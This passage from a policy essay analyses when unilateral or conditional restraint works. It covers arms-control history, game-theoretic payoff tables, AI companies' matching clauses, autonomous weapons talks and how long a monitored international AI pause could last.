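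The order of events does not show who was responding to whom. Trump ordered the space-based interceptors 21 months before China's test. China launched its weapon several months before testing it, so the weapon may have been in orbit before Meink's disclosure. Trevithick and Altman (2026) say in *Pentagon “Aware” Of Chinese Space-Based Weapon Test* that it is unknown whether the launch influenced his announcement. Both countries must have begun development much earlier, and each can now cite the other's weapons as a reason for its own.

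### Comparing the three cases

| | Reprocessing | Biological weapons | Anti-satellite tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost to followers | High for France, Britain and Japan | Low for most states, which had no programme | None for most states, some for Russia, China and India |
| Military value | Indirect, as a source of bomb material | Small in Nixon's view, apparently large in Moscow's | Low, because of the debris |
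| Detecting a breach | Fairly easy, because commercial plants are large | Very hard | Easy |
| What the United States gave up | An industry with no working plant | A working arsenal | Tests it had not carried out since 2008 |
| What others did | Limited exports but continued at home | Most joined the treaty, and the main rival cheated | 37 joined, but no other country that had tested |

A leader's sincerity makes its example more persuasive only if its rivals can see what it has done. A larger sacrifice might be expected to persuade others better because it is stronger proof of sincerity. Nixon gave up the most and got a treaty that nearly every country has now joined, but his sacrifice could not persuade a Soviet government that doubted it had happened.

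France and Britain openly kept reprocessing plants that everyone could see, so ease of detection does not explain which states followed. Detection matters more to whether a promise can be relied on once a state has made it. Both problems arise in AI. Outsiders know within hours when a company publishes a model's weights, but they may not find out for months that it has trained a dangerous model and kept it for its own use. A promise not to train such a model is therefore more like the Biological Weapons Convention than the anti-satellite pledge.

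Of the four factors in the table, how much followers had to give up fits the outcomes best, since states mostly accepted limits that required them to give up little. Three cases cannot prove that this was why they accepted them. Even if each factor could only be high or low, there would be 16 combinations, and these cases cover at most three. The cases also differ in other ways, such as the rivals involved, the state of the Cold War, and whether the United States added threats to its example. All three involve the same leader, which other countries may trust or resent for reasons unrelated to these technologies.

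Comparisons within a case are more informative because they hold more of these things constant. In response to the same American campaign, and in the same few months, France gave up exporting reprocessing plants, which was a small business, but kept its own plants, on which it had based its energy policy. At least 117 countries voted for the UN resolution on anti-satellite tests without making the pledge, though most of them would have given up nothing by making it, so the size of the sacrifice cannot be the whole explanation. Some may have seen no reason to promise not to conduct tests they had no means of conducting. The United States, the leader in this case, showed the same pattern as France, keeping its pledge on tests it did not need while putting weapons it wanted into orbit, and its rivals could see this.

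## Restraint that depends on what others do

The United States attached no conditions when it promised to stop destructive anti-satellite tests, so Russia and China could benefit from the promise without making it themselves. A leader can also make its restraint depend on what others do, which gives it options between holding back alone and going ahead.

A technology leader can hold back for a trial period. The Soviet Union stopped nuclear testing in August 1985 and invited the United States to do the same. It extended the halt several times, but the United States kept testing, and the Soviet Union resumed its own tests in February 1987.

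A leader can also promise to hold back only if enough others make the same promise. The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines needed ratification by any 40 states and took effect within 15 months. The 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests needs ratification by 44 named states, some of which refuse, so it has never taken effect. A strict condition protects states from being the only ones to hold back, but it lets a single holdout keep the treaty from taking effect.

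Finally, a leader can hold back now but reserve the right to go ahead if others do. Most treaties allow this through a withdrawal clause. Some AI companies use a *matching clause*, which lets a party loosen its restraint if others do not hold back.

### Two payoff tables

Whether such conditions are needed, and whether they can work, depends on what each side would gain by going ahead alone. Suppose Norland and one rival can both make drone-swarm software, and each must decide without knowing what the other will do. In each cell of these tables, the first number is Norland's payoff and the second is its rival's.

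In the first case, whoever goes ahead alone gets 4:

| | Rival holds back | Rival goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Norland holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Norland goes ahead | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the rival holds back, Norland gets 4 by going ahead and 3 by holding back. If the rival goes ahead, Norland gets 1 by going ahead and 0 by holding back. Going ahead is better for Norland either way, and the rival can reason the same way, so both end up with 1 when they could have had 3. Game theorists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*.

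In the second case, going ahead alone is worth only 2:

| | Rival holds back | Rival goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Norland holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| Norland goes ahead | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Now Norland does best by matching its rival, whether the rival holds back or goes ahead. This is a *stag hunt*, named after a story about hunters who can catch a stag together or a hare alone. Let *p* be the probability that the rival holds back. Holding back gives Norland 3*p* on average, and going ahead gives it 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is therefore better when *p* is above 50 percent.

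The vacuum argument is much stronger in the prisoner's dilemma, where Norland would do better to go ahead even if it were 99 percent sure that its rival would hold back. In the stag hunt, making the argument can give the rival more reason to go ahead. If Norland announces that it must go ahead because its rival surely will, the rival has less reason to expect restraint.

People who disagree about AI often disagree about which table applies. Someone who thinks the first country to build an AI far more capable than humans could dominate the world will put a high value on going ahead alone. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that this view overlooks three dangers of racing: losing to the rival, provoking a war, and building something that nobody can control.

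Suppose the prize for going ahead alone is 4, but there is a 50 percent chance of losing control of the AI, which would leave everyone with 0. Going ahead alone is then worth 2 on average, which turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. If racing together carries the same risk, its value falls from 1 to 0.5, and Norland should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that its rival will too.

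Norland also needs to know how its rival sees the payoffs. If the rival doubts that anyone could lose control of an AI, it may still think it is in a prisoner's dilemma and go ahead. Norland's best reply would then be to go ahead too, even though it would prefer that both hold back. Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear set on racing to superintelligence. They want the United States to work on safety, both alone and with others, and to avoid provoking a race.

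Conditional restraint can work even in a prisoner's dilemma if the two sides keep meeting. Suppose each side holds back until the other breaks the agreement, then goes ahead for good. Breaking it gains 1 point immediately (4 instead of 3) but loses 2 in every later round (1 instead of 3). With these payoffs, holding back is better if the chance of another round is always above one third. But each side has to notice when the other cheats and still be able to respond, which it can't do if cheating has already given the other a decisive advantage.

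### States that left the landmine treaty

The landmine treaty forbids its members to use, make, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines. Russia never joined, but the three Baltic states did, and Finland and Poland followed in 2012. In March 2025, the defence ministers of Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania recommended leaving, and two weeks later Finland announced that it intended to leave too. The Baltic withdrawals took effect in December 2025, Finland's in January 2026 and Poland's in February.

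The ministers said the military threat to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had grown significantly and that their forces needed more freedom to choose their weapons. Russia had used mines on a huge scale in Ukraine and attacked there with large numbers of infantry. Mines are a cheap way to slow such attacks along a border like Finland's, which is more than 1,300 kilometres long. All five countries promised to keep following the laws of war.

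Russia's position on the treaty had not changed since these countries joined, but they had come to think they could lose more by holding back while Russia did not. If the payoff for holding back alone in the stag hunt table fell from 0 to −3, Norland would need to be more than 80 percent sure that its rival would hold back, up from 50 percent. A state can therefore abandon a rule because its situation has become more dangerous, even if its rival is no less likely to cooperate.

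Critics, including the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), replied that civilians make up more than 80 percent of recorded mine casualties, and that mines keep killing for decades after a war ends. They also argued that rules of war are pointless if states follow them only in peacetime. Norway, which also borders Russia, stayed in the treaty. Its foreign minister warned that weakening the commitment would make it easier for warring parties elsewhere to use mines again.

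Norway also borders Russia and stayed in the treaty, so a Russian border did not by itself force a country to leave, although Norway's is much shorter than Finland's. About 160 states remain, but most of them do not expect an invasion, so their staying is little evidence of how well the rule would hold if they did.

### Safety policies with matching clauses

Companies face a similar problem when a competitor releases a dangerous product. A company can add a matching clause to its pledge, stating in advance when it would loosen its rules and which ones it would keep. Google's pledge not to build AI for weapons had no such clause, and Google deleted the pledge after its competitors failed to make similar ones.

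OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a policy for managing the risk of severe harm from the company's most capable models. When announcing this version, OpenAI wrote that it might adjust its requirements if another leading developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". It set four conditions for doing so:

- It must rigorously confirm that the risks have really changed.
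- It must publicly acknowledge the adjustment.
- It must judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It must keep its own safeguards at a more protective level.

According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023 committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic dropped that promise in version 3 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February. Version 3 has an appendix titled "Commitments Related to Competitors", which Anthropic kept in version 3.4 that July.

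Time magazine reported that the new policy commits Anthropic to match or surpass its competitors' safety efforts. The policy also commits the company to delay development if its leaders judge both that Anthropic is ahead of everyone else and that the risk of catastrophe is significant.

Anthropic's reason was a version of the vacuum argument. It warned in its policy that if one developer paused while others moved forward without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the responsible developer would lose its ability to do safety research. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, telling Time that unilateral commitments did not seem to make sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

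The argument for making restraint depend on what others do is plausible when a competitor has already released a comparable model. Suppose criminals can download a model that helps them carry out 100 attacks. A second company's strict safeguards may then prevent few of those attacks while also turning away some defenders. A promise that a company can keep may also do more good than a stricter one it later abandons.

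Matching clauses could let the least careful company set the standard for all. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of OpenAI's clause soon after OpenAI published it. The clause requires OpenAI to stay more careful than the company it is responding to, but if that company has almost no safeguards, OpenAI could still weaken its own a great deal.

OpenAI's third condition limits how far the company can loosen its safeguards, but it may fail when several companies adopt the same condition. If there are already 100 attacks and five companies each loosen their safeguards enough to allow 4 more, each can say it added only 4 percent, though together they added 20 percent. Glover's bandits had the same excuse when each took a single bean from every plate.

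A matching clause is also a weak deterrent. Under a treaty, a country that cheats may face a rival that has resumed its weapons programme. A careless AI company loses much less if OpenAI relaxes its safeguards. It might lose some customers, but it may also welcome a lower standard for the whole industry.

Anthropic's condition about being ahead also creates a problem when two companies each think the other is slightly ahead, because neither then has to delay. When models are as close as Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, it may often be unclear which company is ahead. Still, Anthropic decided in November to delay training its next model, even though it had dropped its promise to pause.

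Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was already partly conditional before version 3. A footnote in the 2024 version let Anthropic lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones. Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge the risk and press the US government for regulation. Version 3 was still a substantial change, and a commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the forum LessWrong, described it as a massive move from an unconditional policy to a conditional one.

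By holding back first, Anthropic may also have helped create rules that bind its competitors, an effect that the argument for matching clauses tends to leave out. GovAI, a research institute, reports that 11 other companies adopted similar frameworks after Anthropic published the first, and that the frameworks became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. But the companies copied the general format more than the promise to pause, as OpenAI's clause shows.

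### Autonomous weapons after the November talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which 128 countries have ratified. In September 2026, an expert group agreed on possible elements of an agreement, "without prejudging its nature", according to a United Nations transcript. That wording left open whether the agreement would be legally binding.

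Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama then proposed that the convention's review conference in November should start negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, wanted negotiations to start in 2026, and the ICRC wanted governments to draft binding rules within a year. Halfway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counted 98 supporters, just over half of the UN's members.

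The United States, Russia and Israel had already signalled that they were reluctant to accept binding rules. According to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026), Russia delayed the opening by objecting to the agenda, and the United States proposed five years of talks on optional guidelines. On 21 November, the negotiators announced a compromise that gives countries two more years to work out rules, which may or may not be binding. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the compromise a "significant achievement", while campaigners called it a delay.

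The convention's consensus rule makes any agreement hard to reach. If each of the 128 members independently had only a 1 percent chance of objecting, the chance that none would object would be about 28 percent. Some of the strongest military powers are much more than 1 percent likely to object.

Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could negotiate it outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons and start without the major powers. After a review conference of that convention failed to ban landmines in 1996, Canada led separate talks that produced the landmine treaty the next year. But members of an autonomous weapons treaty might leave if a neighbour outside it threatened them, as five states left the landmine treaty.

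Leaving would be easier if voters supported it. An Ipsos poll of 28 countries around the end of 2020 found that 61 percent of respondents opposed the use of autonomous weapons. In *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* (2016), Michael Horowitz, one of the political scientists who studied drone sales, used survey experiments to test how firm such opposition is. He gave American adults different information about the weapons, and those who read that other countries or armed groups were developing them were significantly more willing to support American development.

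This suggests that some Americans want restraint only if others show it too, as Norland does in the stag hunt. If they had seen the choice as a prisoner's dilemma, they would have supported the weapons whether or not rivals had them. But Horowitz asked about imagined situations, in one country, years before the current generation of AI.

Ondřej Rosendorf, Michal Smetana and Marek Vranka found in *Algorithmic Aversion?* (2024) that Americans' attitudes to autonomous weapons also depended significantly on whether they thought such weapons made more mistakes than those under human control. Public opposition could therefore weaken as the technology improves, even if no rival deploys it.

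### Making a promise believable

A conditional promise works only if the other side believes it. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) study a hard case in which the United States is close to developing AI powerful enough to threaten another country's survival. A rival that expects this may attack first. The United States might reduce that danger by showing that it would not use that AI against the rival.

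International relations scholars often look for *costly signals*, actions a government would be unlikely to take unless it meant what it said. One kind, *tying hands*, means making a promise in a way that would hurt the government if it broke it. For example, a president can make the promise publicly, so that breaking it would damage the country's reputation.

Patell and Guest see two problems with such signals. The first is that AI could make the reward for breaking the promise enormous. If an aggressive government expected to gain 100 from using its new power and lose 10 in reputation, it would make the promise, wait and then break it. Rivals would learn nothing from the promise. Countries also care about their reputations mostly because they have to deal with each other again, and a country that dominated all the others might stop caring.

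The second problem is that governments change. A sincere president may lose the next election, or become more aggressive once victory seems easy. Trump's withdrawal from the Iran nuclear deal and Washington's reversals over AI chip sales are recent reasons for rivals to worry.

A *foreclosure guarantee* would address both problems by making the threatening action very difficult or impossible. Patell and Guest discuss hardware that would prevent an AI from having certain capabilities, though they warn that some of the strongest options need technology that does not exist yet. Rivals would also need to be able to check the hardware, or they might doubt the guarantee, as Soviet officials doubted Nixon.

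Preventing an attack is easier if the rival is uncertain about what will happen. Suppose the rival sees a 50 percent chance that such decisive power is possible, a 50 percent chance that the United States would get it first, and a 40 percent chance that the United States would then use it against the rival. Multiplying these gives a 10 percent risk. If the rival would attack only when the risk was above 8 percent, the United States could prevent an attack by lowering the perceived chance that it would use the power from 40 to 30 percent, which reduces the risk to 7.5 percent. If the rival were certain that the power was possible and that the United States would get it first, that chance would have to fall from 40 to 8 percent.

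These measures apply mainly to governments, but companies' behaviour can affect whether rivals believe those governments. Patell and Guest cite evidence that Chinese military researchers treated Google DeepMind's achievements as part of American state power. The American government's assurances may therefore persuade few people in Beijing if American companies appear to be racing.

### How long a shared pause could last

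An agreement between both sides to pause AI development would avoid some of these problems, because neither would gain decisive power while the agreement held. But each would still have to worry that the other was secretly continuing. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how long two countries could keep such an agreement.

In one scenario, a leading country and a follower six months behind it both stop developing more capable AI but continue safety research. If the follower cheated at the start of the pause, it would need 12 months to catch up, because most of its progress comes from learning about the leader's advances, and there is less to learn as the gap closes. But both countries' computing power keeps doubling every six months, so the longer the pause lasts, the faster a cheater could catch up, even though the gap in ability has not changed.

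Gan's payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma. Each country gets 2.5 if both pause, 1.0 if both race, 3.2 if it cheats successfully and 0.6 if it pauses while the other cheats. Without monitoring, both would race. Monitoring helps because a country that discovers cheating in time can restart its own programme, which leaves the cheater with 1.0 instead of 3.2.

The maximum length of the pause follows in three steps:

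1. Cheating must not pay. A successful cheater gains 0.7 over cooperating, and one that is caught gets 2.2 less than a successful one. The chance of being caught in time must therefore be at least 0.7 ÷ 2.2, or about 32 percent.
2. Monitoring must not cost too much. Gan measures it by how many times a month, on average, it would detect a secret programme. Each country gains 1.5 from pausing together, and he sets the cost of monitoring at 27 per unit, so neither would pay for more than 1.5 ÷ 27, or about 0.056 detections a month.
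3. At that rate, it takes 6.89 months to reach a 32 percent chance of detection. Gan calls this the *critical window*. If a cheater could catch up faster than that, the monitoring needed to deter it would cost more than the agreement is worth.

| Month of the pause | Months a cheating follower needs to catch up | Detections a month needed to deter it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 |
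| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 |

The countries would keep the agreement voluntarily only until month 18.9, when the catch-up time falls below 6.89 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to month 31.8, while doubling the cost rules out an agreement from the start. If both sides also had to do the same amount of safety research, the pause could last until month 25.5, because cooperating would be safer and therefore worth more.

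These dates are illustrations, not forecasts. Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring himself, and took several other figures from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. His model assumes that inspectors never raise false alarms and that the follower always has 12 months to respond if the leader cheats. If growing computing power shortened that time too, the agreement could end as early as month 12.4.

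Another assumption is that a country loses its strategic position as soon as its rival overtakes it. Yet in Gan's own simulation of a 36-month pause, a leader overtaken by the follower would still be first to build AI that surpasses human scientists. The time until the follower overtakes the leader therefore matters only if a temporary lead is useful in itself.

The required level of deterrence may also be too low for a nervous government. With a 32 percent chance of detection, a cheater would succeed 68 percent of the time. Cutting the cheater's chance of success to 10 percent at the start of the pause would take about 0.19 detections a month, more than three times the rate Gan's countries would pay for.

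The result also depends on how dangerous a race would be. In the scenario Gan uses, a race carries an 80 percent chance of catastrophe, so the leader would rather let the follower cheat than restart the race. Its threat to respond is therefore not believable at first. After 6.1 months of safety research, a race would be safe enough to make the threat believable, but the agreement would still run out at month 10.4. Believing that a race would be disastrous makes an agreement more valuable but can also make it harder to enforce.

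Closer rivals have less time. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader and were still six months behind, it could catch up in 4.4 months, so no agreement would be possible at Gan's baseline cost. Six months may overstate the American lead, since the leading open-weight models of 2026 came out roughly two to seven months behind the best closed models, not counting unreleased ones.

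Inspectors would also need something they can count, such as AI chips. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes an agreement that would forbid training above a set amount of computing and put large groups of AI chips in monitored data centres. This is possible partly because only a few factories make the most advanced chips, and training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 of them.

Better methods could undermine such a limit by reducing the number of chips needed. Barnett cites estimates that the computing required for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A model that needs 10,000 chips today would need about 1,100 in two years at the slowest rate and about three at the fastest. He therefore thinks a lasting agreement would also have to restrict some research.

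Barnett argues that governments should act before anyone trains a catastrophically dangerous model, because such a model could run on a few chips and nobody could prove to a rival that they had deleted every copy. He recommends steps that would keep a future pause possible while sacrificing relatively little today. For example, tracking the location of AI chips does not require a country to slow down or to trust its rival's promises.
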